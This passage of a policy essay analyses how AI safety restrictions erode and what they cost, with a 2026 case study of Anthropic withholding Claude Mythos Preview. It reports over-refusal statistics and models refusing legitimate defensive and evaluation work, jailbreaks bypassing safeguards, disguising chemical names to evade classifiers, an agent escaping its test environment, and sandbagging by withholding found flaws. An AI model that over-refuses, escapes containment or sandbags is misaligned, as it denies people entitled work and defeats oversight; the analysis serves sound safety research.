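Some erosion is public. When a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions, every developer can know the same day, so D is close to zero. Developers can also prepare beforehand, because open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by some months. Published scaffolds and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) are also easy to notice.

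Noticing the erosion is not enough if nobody responds. The UK AI Security Institute broke one system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Its experts needed more than seven hours, and had to invent a new method, to get past the safeguards of another system released six months later. With an open-weight model, the developer can't repair the safeguards on copies that others have downloaded. R is then effectively infinite for any repair to the model, so the useful responses are outside the model, such as fixing the software it might attack.

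Hidden erosion includes private jailbreaks, undiscovered thefts of a model's weights, and sandbagging. The developer may learn of it only from the damage. Suppose one restriction lasts twelve months and erodes visibly, while another lasts twenty-four but erodes unseen. If a replacement takes three months to build, the developer can have it ready before the first restriction fails. The second delays the danger by another year, but the agent or its users can then exploit its failure until someone notices, and for the three months it takes to build a replacement. Which restriction is better depends on how much damage they could do in that time.

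A developer who cannot detect erosion can still plan for it by replacing the limit on a fixed date, whatever the tests show. The developer has to set that date using a pessimistic guess of how long the limit will last. Too much pessimism means replacing a limit that still works, but a guess that is too optimistic leaves the developer with the drawbacks of a limit that no longer protects anyone.

### How specific the companies' promises are

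Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. According to Karnofsky, early versions required companies to set up processes to ensure they test often enough. How often is enough depends on how long a company needs to respond. Testing every three months may be enough for a company that has a replacement ready, but not for one that still has to invent it.

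The frameworks are vague about responses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An outsider can hardly estimate R from such promises. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

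Stelling and colleagues want companies to build safety margins into their thresholds, because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. A company could calculate its margin from its own testing and response times, as in the example with the 30 per cent alarm. Others could check that margin only if the company published the longest interval between tests, the changes that trigger an extra test, the effort it puts into elicitation, and the time it needs to install a replacement.

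The wording has legal consequences in California, where SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company can clearly break a promise to retest every three months, but it is hard to break a promise to retest "as appropriate".

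## What a restriction costs in usefulness

A developer who replaces a limit early, to be safe, gives up work that the system could still have done. Every restriction makes a system somewhat less useful for legitimate purposes. The developer has to use extra computing, and users get worse answers and have some requests refused. The average loss is often small, but people whose work lies close to the forbidden subject can lose a lot.

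### Leaving knowledge out

When O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's training data, the filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training itself. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. They repeated a little of the remaining text to replace what they had removed, and found no loss in performance on unrelated tasks such as common-sense reasoning.

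Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, only 44 per cent of the text that project's classifier flagged was hazardous. Their own method, which concentrates knowledge of a subject in one part of the model and then deletes that part, is less affected by labelling mistakes but slowed training on general knowledge by 6 per cent.

Roland and colleagues found that filtered models did as well on general text and code as an unfiltered model trained with 99 per cent of the computing. Filtering costs more when a company wants several versions of a model, such as one with virology for vaccine researchers and one with cybersecurity for network defenders. Each version needs its own training run, so five versions cost five times as much to train as one. Roland and colleagues' removable modules needed only one run for all the versions.

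Removing a subject from a model harms its knowledge of neighbouring subjects more than its general knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi tried to remove medicine from models with about a billion parameters while keeping biology. The table shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers (higher numbers are worse).

| Method | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine, the target |
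|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Filtering single words and phrases | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| RMU, applied after training | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Suppression during training | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Both kinds of filtering reduced ability in biology about a third as much as ability in medicine, while suppression during training reduced it only a seventh as much. Rathi and Radford found that filtering single words reduces medical ability as much as filtering documents does, while reducing biology ability less. The table is consistent with their finding because the document filter removed much less medical ability than the other methods. A document filter strict enough to match them would probably have harmed biology more.

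Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can make a model refuse requests it should answer. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data was filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model whose data was filtered by word learned to tell them apart, and refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did.

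Restricting a model's ability in one subject sometimes has little effect on its performance in neighbouring ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties. Performance on other proteins was practically unchanged, although about $80 of computing was enough to restore the lost ability on viral proteins. Apparently the models had learned little from viral proteins that helped with the rest. Biology and medicine overlap much more, as do repairing and attacking software, so restricting one would probably impair the other more.

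### Training a model to refuse or forget

Changing a finished model can reduce its usefulness far more. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions. Its average score on tests of biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7 to 47.9 per cent. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. RMU, the unlearning method, left the average at 72.7 per cent on the same tests.

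The unlearned model, by contrast, refused none of the virology questions when it had to write out its answers, but it got only 24.7 per cent right, compared with 34.3 per cent before unlearning. A student who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but may not notice a wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues propose a way to restrict a model with less loss of usefulness. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent, as it always is in normal use. The average score stayed at 74.2, and the model refused only 33 of the ordinary virology questions. But the model still has the hazardous knowledge, so the method is meant only for models whose weights the developer keeps private.

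Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance loss from safety training comes from controlling models' capabilities, and less from teaching them to follow people's intentions. Excessive refusals fit this conjecture, but it is hard to test while developers do both kinds of training at once.

Commercial models also differ widely in how many harmless requests they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) compared how three Claude models handled toxins and harmless biological sequences in a screening task. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins, 76 per cent, but only 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. A model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can evidently avoid much of the loss in usefulness without giving up the protection.

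### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can restrict a model without changing it by using other models to filter its conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described such a filter at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They listed permitted and forbidden subjects, generated examples of both, and trained classifiers to recognise the forbidden ones. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the filter, compared with 14 per cent without it. The filter also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

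Anthropic's later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computing. It first runs a very simple check on the model's internal activity, which adds almost no computing because the model has already produced that activity. Only suspicious conversations go to a second classifier that needs more computing. The filter flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000, and was the hardest to break of the systems the researchers tested.

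They report a 40-fold saving in computing, but the comparison is with an intermediate design that cost about 50 per cent more than the first filter. If those proportions carry over, the added running cost fell from 23.7 per cent to a little under 1 per cent:

23.7 × 1.5 / 40 ≈ 0.9

The average rate of wrong refusals over all traffic is a poor guide to the rate for any one profession, because most people never ask about dangerous chemistry. Suppose 1 per cent of requests come from chemists, and all the wrongly refused requests are theirs. An overall rate of 0.38 per cent would then mean that 38 per cent of chemists' requests are wrongly refused. At an overall rate of 0.05 per cent, the share would still be 5 per cent.

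A filter may also leave attackers who bypass it with a worse model than honest users have. To get past the older filter, attackers had to disguise their questions and make the model disguise its answers, for example by replacing the names of chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such methods on hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent correctly when asked normally, but only 32 and 49 per cent under the two disguises.

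### Withheld tools, autonomy and memory

To measure how much usefulness a model loses without a tool, researchers would give it the same ordinary work with and without the tool. The comparisons of scaffolds are close to this test. A better scaffold doubled one model's score on programming tasks, so a developer who used only the worse one would give up half of the useful work. Likewise, Claude Fable 5 would lose the benefit of its notes if Anthropic banned lasting memory.

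Tests of security work support the same conclusion, but less clearly. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, the security company Semgrep measured how well AI systems find a flaw that lets one user open another user's data. Two set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, scored 28 and 37 per cent, while Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61 per cent. Semgrep was testing its own product, and the systems differed in more than their tools, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a missing tool reduces performance.

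The tools that erode a restriction are often the same ones that make the system useful. A better scaffold that helps the software agent repair programs will probably also help the agent break into them. Developers can filter out one subject and keep most of the system's other knowledge, but they can't easily give an agent a memory that works only for legitimate tasks.

Limits on autonomy take up people's time. Suppose the agent in the running example completes 60 repairs a day, and an engineer spends five minutes checking each one and carrying it to another machine, for a total of five hours a day. If the next model is twice as fast, the same rule takes ten hours. Anthropic reduced its filter's overhead with better engineering, but a rule that requires a person to approve everything takes more of people's time as the AI improves.

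### When defenders need what attackers want

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Vaccine researchers study how viruses spread, and a weapon-maker might too. Lee and colleagues looked at how their model represented questions internally, and found that 43 per cent of the ordinary virology questions fell in the region that held most of the hazardous ones. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much.

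Without security expertise, the software agent may likewise fail to recognise a dangerous flaw or be unable to tell whether its repair worked. Engineers often check such repairs by attacking the program.

In July 2026, a commercial frontier model refused to help Hugging Face defend its systems against an AI agent that had entered them, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports. The company therefore turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

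Refusals can also prevent people from testing a model's safety. The non-profit SaferAI gave models offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. This result doesn't measure how often Claude refuses wrongly, since it should perhaps refuse a stranger who asks for an attack. But SaferAI had a good reason to ask, and an evaluator who can't finish a test can't tell what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

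People disagree about how much defenders lose when a model is restricted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. If Papadatos is right, giving both sides the same model favours the attacker, at least until the slower defenders catch up.

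Developers can reduce the loss of usefulness by giving trusted users more access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a database and let its filtered model consult the database only when serving those users. This would put to use the model's ability to draw on documents in its prompt, which is a weakness when anyone can supply them. Somebody still has to decide whom to trust, and defenders the company doesn't know won't get access.

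### The case for narrow systems

Some writers think that society could get most of the benefits of AI from systems that are not general agents, such as Carlsmith's specialist in one kind of science. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. One might search the medical literature, another propose molecules and a third plan experiments. None would pursue long-term goals of its own. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for "tool AI". He considers the combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy dangerous, so he wants developers to build systems that lack at least one of the three.

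If they are right, a restriction makes a system only slightly less useful wherever people can define the task well. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support from biology, writing that specialised models are driving rapid advances in biotechnology and that their small size makes them easier to train and share. They also warn that such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so a narrow system isn't automatically safe.

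Carlsmith gives the usual reply that buyers want flexible systems and that several narrow ones can together act as a general agent. For example, a company that pays for a software agent also wants it to understand a customer's complaint, ask what went wrong and explain the fix.

Drexler would accept much of this. He expects the services to be general as a collection, since some of them would develop new ones, but argues that the collection need not be a single agent with its own goals. The disagreement is therefore largely about who coordinates the services. People who choose each step keep control but slow the work down. A company can avoid the delay by letting another AI choose the steps, but this recreates much of what specialization was meant to avoid. An ordinary scaffold may be enough for this, so specialization can erode without anyone retraining a model.

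### How cost speeds up erosion

People look for ways around a limit that makes a system much less useful to them. The engineers in the running example paste security manuals into the agent's files because the agent works badly without them. They mean no harm, but each exception weakens the restriction.

If technical progress alone would halve a limit's effect in a time *h*ₜ, and exceptions alone would halve it in a time *h*ₑ, the combined half-life *h* is given by

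1/h = 1/hₜ + 1/hₑ

With technical progress alone eroding it, the agent's restriction had a half-life of six months and bought twelve months. If the restriction is so inconvenient that exceptions alone would also halve its effect in six months, the half-life drops to three months and the restriction buys six. If exceptions alone would take thirty months to halve its effect, the half-life is five months and the restriction buys ten. A less inconvenient restriction can therefore last longer than a more inconvenient one that is technically just as strong.

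Users can also leave a restricted model for a competitor. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at agentic work, for roughly half the running cost. A successor, GLM-5.3, has few effective safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders.

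The people a filter is meant to stop have the strongest reason to switch systems, because a working filter refuses them nearly every time. An ordinary user who is wrongly refused once in 2,000 requests has little reason to leave. When honest users leave, misuse doesn't necessarily increase, but the careful developer loses income. If the danger is that an agent will act on its own, each customer who moves to an unrestricted agent also adds to it directly. Hugging Face's choice shows why a customer might switch, but one emergency is little evidence of how many do.

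Developers don't always give up a limit that makes a system less useful or more expensive to run. Sharma and colleagues considered their filter practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that its refusals and computing costs had limited its viability, and Anthropic responded by building a filter that is cheaper to run and protects better. Some buyers also want limits, because a chatbot that talks to their customers can damage their reputation. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

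A restriction that barely reduces usefulness has little value if it fails to block harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the third model in the *BioFirewall* comparison, refused only one harmless sequence, but it refused none of the toxins.

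## What withholding a model bought in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and its open-weight successors

A restriction that makes a system less useful can still be worthwhile if people use the extra time it gives them. The clearest recent test began in April 2026, when Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to selected defenders without reducing its abilities. The restriction became less effective as other developers built models that could do much the same things and let anyone download them.

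### From April to November

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the skill to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, it was the first model to carry out an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

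Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, whose twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners were to search their own software and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. IAPS's policy analysis *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program", because defenders get the ability before others do.

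| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Some partners are already using Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, with limits on high-risk cyber uses |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights |
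| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights for two weeks |
| 23 October | The Chinese developer Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3.1 Pro online and promises the weights by 4 November |

In June, Anthropic also released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards, to the general public. The strictest withholding therefore lasted about two months.

The Chinese developers also added restrictions. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai used the two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards while giving selected security partners access, in a much shorter version of Glasswing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing its weights.

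### How far behind the open models were

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compares open and closed models on the same tasks and counts the months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model it matches. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025.

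Other groups got similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found the model's cyber ability on par with that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, used an index of many cyber benchmarks to put the lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag in general ability, averaging four months since January.

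All these figures are backward-looking, comparing an open model with the older closed model it has caught up with. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. Defenders needed the forward-looking figure in April, but nobody had it. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Mythos Preview at 57 on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for a browser component.

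AISI published more evidence on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), after running both models on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026) summarises the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On a small company network with ordinary protections, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. When the attack had to start from outside a more tightly secured version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither broke into the best-secured network, which OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra models solved in every completed run. Ten or twelve attempts per network are too few to rule out a modest difference between Kimi and Mythos 5.

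Kimi refused none of the tasks. Despite Moonshot's cut in hacking data, the model evidently at least matched June's best closed models, though it is unclear how much the cut weakened it without an uncut version for comparison. The model also improved quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers gave the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, an overall score of 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 for top US models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. The July and December tests differ, but they suggest that an open developer can close much of a gap in three months without building a new model from scratch.

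It is harder to establish when an open model first matched Mythos Preview itself. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at reproducing known flaws and came close to it on ExploitBench. Those results would put the date at the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish the weights, just under five months after Anthropic's announcement. But Epoch's index places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, roughly level with those of February, before Mythos Preview existed. A safer date is early November, seven months after the announcement, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even that is uncertain, because AISI's December tests did not cover exploit writing, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

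### Why access spreads anyway

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a lead of this kind is temporary. As chips and training methods improve, a developer needs less money to reach any given level of ability, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements help the richest developers, who use them to reach new levels first. The leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while each ability it had to itself spreads to others.

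Open weights let an ability spread abruptly, because once one developer has paid for the training and published the result, everyone else pays only to run the model. That cost is falling too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1,000 in April would cost about $220 in November. The estimate helps predict what attackers would pay to use an ability once they have a suitable model, but not how soon they will have one.

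In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28. In the December tests, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

If an ability is going to spread, it makes sense to focus on managing the time before it does. The policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the period between an ability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. She argued that trying to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading altogether is the wrong approach. During the buffer, software companies can fix flaws, for instance, and hospitals can replace old systems.

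For Mythos Preview, the buffer was about five to seven months. The rule is that protection must outlast detection and response. Anthropic's announcement had cut the detection delay almost to zero, since everyone who read the news knew what was coming, so whether the buffer was long enough depended on how fast defenders could respond.

### What the defenders did with the time

Mosk measured the response by counting publicly disclosed software flaws, which receive an identifier in an international register. The study compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join. The data cover October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

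Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the firms without it, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage:

effect = (change at Glasswing firms) − (change at Chinese firms)

The changes are in logarithms, so large and small firms can be compared by percentage. The estimated effect was 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, access more than doubled the number of flaws a firm disclosed. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, increased about two and a half times.

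The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. The typical time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog would have lengthened it. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32. Repairs did not slow down either. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent on a set of flaws that an outside programme reported to vendors.

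Outside researchers, who earn bounties for the flaws they report, also responded. Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies that never had the model.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Those firms could buy other advanced American models, so this figure may be closer to what Mythos Preview added to the tools already on sale. But the comparison ends in May, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

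Glasswing provided money as well as a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models could already find many flaws, so part of the surge may reflect a sudden rise in spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla reportedly used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6 (*The Oracle's Gambit*, 2026).

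### Why fixes fell behind discoveries

The security company VulnCheck reached a much less favourable verdict on Glasswing. Its researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found through the project, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported in November. Anthropic had found 37,966 candidate flaws and listed 7,349 in the ledger. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity was left with 5,276:

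| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

After seven months, only about 4 per cent of the confirmed flaws were marked as fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

This is compatible with Mosk's finding that repairs did not slow down, because the two counts cover different things. Mosk followed flaws in the products of some of the world's richest technology firms, which have large security teams. Many of the reports in the ledger went to maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. Mosk also counted only published flaws, and firms usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so a flaw still awaiting repair usually doesn't appear in those data. The ledger counts it as a failure. The ledger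 may also miss some repairs that nobody has marked.

Mosk recognises that unpublished flaws may be piling up even at the Glasswing firms. By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The 13 firms together made about 470 additional disclosures a month. At that rate, they would need about 21 months to publish 10,000 flaws, three times the longer estimate of the buffer.

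There were too few people to check the findings and fix the flaws. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and it began sending unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them, which left the checking to them. By November, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports and analysed 34. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were confirmed as minor ones. A better model finds flaws faster, but the extra findings can slow the response if nobody hires more people to check and fix them.

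Published fixes don't help everyone immediately either, because many users are slow to install them. Neither Mosk's study nor the ledger covers installation.

### What happened in the autumn

Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws up to September. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, because the Glasswing firms were publishing many more flaws that no attacker had been using. The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same compared with other large firms.

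If defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days (flaws already under attack when they become public) should eventually fall too. It had not fallen by September. Mosk notes that attackers had probably prepared most of those attacks before April, and that the counts are too small to show a moderate change in either direction.

In October, so many critical flaws became public, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". The disclosures were an ambiguous sign, because flaws become public when defenders find them as well as when attackers use them. Clearer evidence of attacks came on 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold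 access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

The timing fits the end of the buffer, since Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused the rise. Resold access to closed models would have been a problem even without open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released too late to explain the rise in October.

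Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, had argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had by then reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of harm. He expected that a leak would have caused more security incidents and been bad for society, but would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a sudden change. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it", and doubted whether "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

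Lambert's inference from what happened in August to what would have happened in April has a gap. Defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for about five months when GLM-5.3 arrived, so a quiet September could mean either that the ability was never very dangerous or that defenders had fixed the flaws attackers would have found first. If Epoch's index is right, GLM-5.3 was also weaker than Mythos Preview, which makes its release a poor stand-in for an April leak of Mythos Preview.

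People who warned of disaster have also become less certain. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin saying in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50.

A study by Epoch AI, which Lambert discusses, shows what an open model can do during the patch gap, the period when a fix exists but has not reached everyone who needs it. Epoch's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. Mozilla's 271 fixes had evidently not protected all Firefox users. Lambert replies that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

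### How much of the delay came from withholding

Open models already trailed closed ones, including those anyone could pay to use, before Anthropic withheld anything, so Project Glasswing can't be credited with the whole five to seven months. How much time Anthropic gained by withholding the model depends on what it would otherwise have done with it.

| Alternative in April | What ended the advantage | Time bought |
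|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | An open model of similar ability, between late August and early November | About five to seven months |
| Sell access to everyone, with safeguards | Fable 5, in June | About two months |
| The same, if GPT-5.5 was just as dangerous | GPT-5.5, on 23 April | 16 days |

Anthropic sells access to its models and doesn't publish their weights, so the more realistic alternative to withholding is a public release with safeguards. Compared with that, withholding bought about two months, and only against people who could have bypassed the safeguards. The 16-day figure is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch found that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was much better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three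 months ahead.

Withholding Mythos Preview might also have slowed developers of open-weight models, because they couldn't train on its answers as they can on a public model's. The release dates give little support for a large effect. GLM-5.2 took four months to match Opus 4.6 on short tasks, even though Anthropic had sold Opus 4.6 openly. Open-weight models took between one and three months longer than that to match Mythos Preview, but the estimates for individual models vary by about as much, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance to match.

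The restriction shut out many defenders as well as attackers during those two months. Chinese and Russian companies could not get the model at all, and independent researchers had to rely on weaker ones. If Anthropic had offered the model to everyone with safeguards, the safeguards might have blocked some defensive work, but more defenders could have started in April.

*The Oracle's Gambit* examines whether the benefit of a short head start for some outweighs this drawback. It models the release as a game in which the developer chooses how long trusted partners have the model to themselves, and defenders and attackers then respond. With figures chosen to resemble the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best choice was a window of 24 rounds, ahead of immediate release and never releasing the model. It lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When the assumptions varied, some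 early-access period remained the best choice in at least 80 per cent of cases. Rounds in the game don't translate directly into months, so the result supports a limited window more than any particular length.

### What human attackers reveal about a strategic AI

The evidence from 2026 concerns people who had to wait for a model. Mythos Preview itself already had its abilities and was running at Anthropic and its partners before the public had heard of it. If it had been seeking power, keeping it from the public would have reduced the number of places where it ran, but would not have delayed the danger in places where it was already running. Rules about which customers could use a model were also irrelevant in July, when an agent running on OpenAI's models left its test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems.

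Some of the evidence about criminals still applies when the attacker is an AI. Neither can exploit a repaired flaw, so the extra disclosures at the Glasswing firms should also make it harder for an escaped agent to spread. The shortage of people to check and fix flaws would slow the response to either kind of attacker. The measured lag is also relevant to a strategic agent built on an open model, because such an agent can't exist until somebody publishes a capable enough model.

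The calm until September is much weaker evidence about a strategic agent than about criminals. Criminals are numerous and want money soon, so if a new tool made attacks much more profitable, the number of attacks should rise within months. A strategic agent could find a flaw and wait years to use it. Mosk's count of exploited flaws would be the same whether no such agent existed or one was waiting. Human attackers also tend to take the easiest targets, which is why ordinary security practice stops most of them, but an agent that wanted control of one particular server would keep looking for a way into it.

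Glasswing also relied on the model to report what it found. Partners who worry that a model might withhold flaws could plant known ones in their code and count how many it reports. To tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability, they would have to compare its results with another model's. Even then, a model that recognised which flaws were planted could report those and withhold others.

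## Whether postponing a danger makes it smaller

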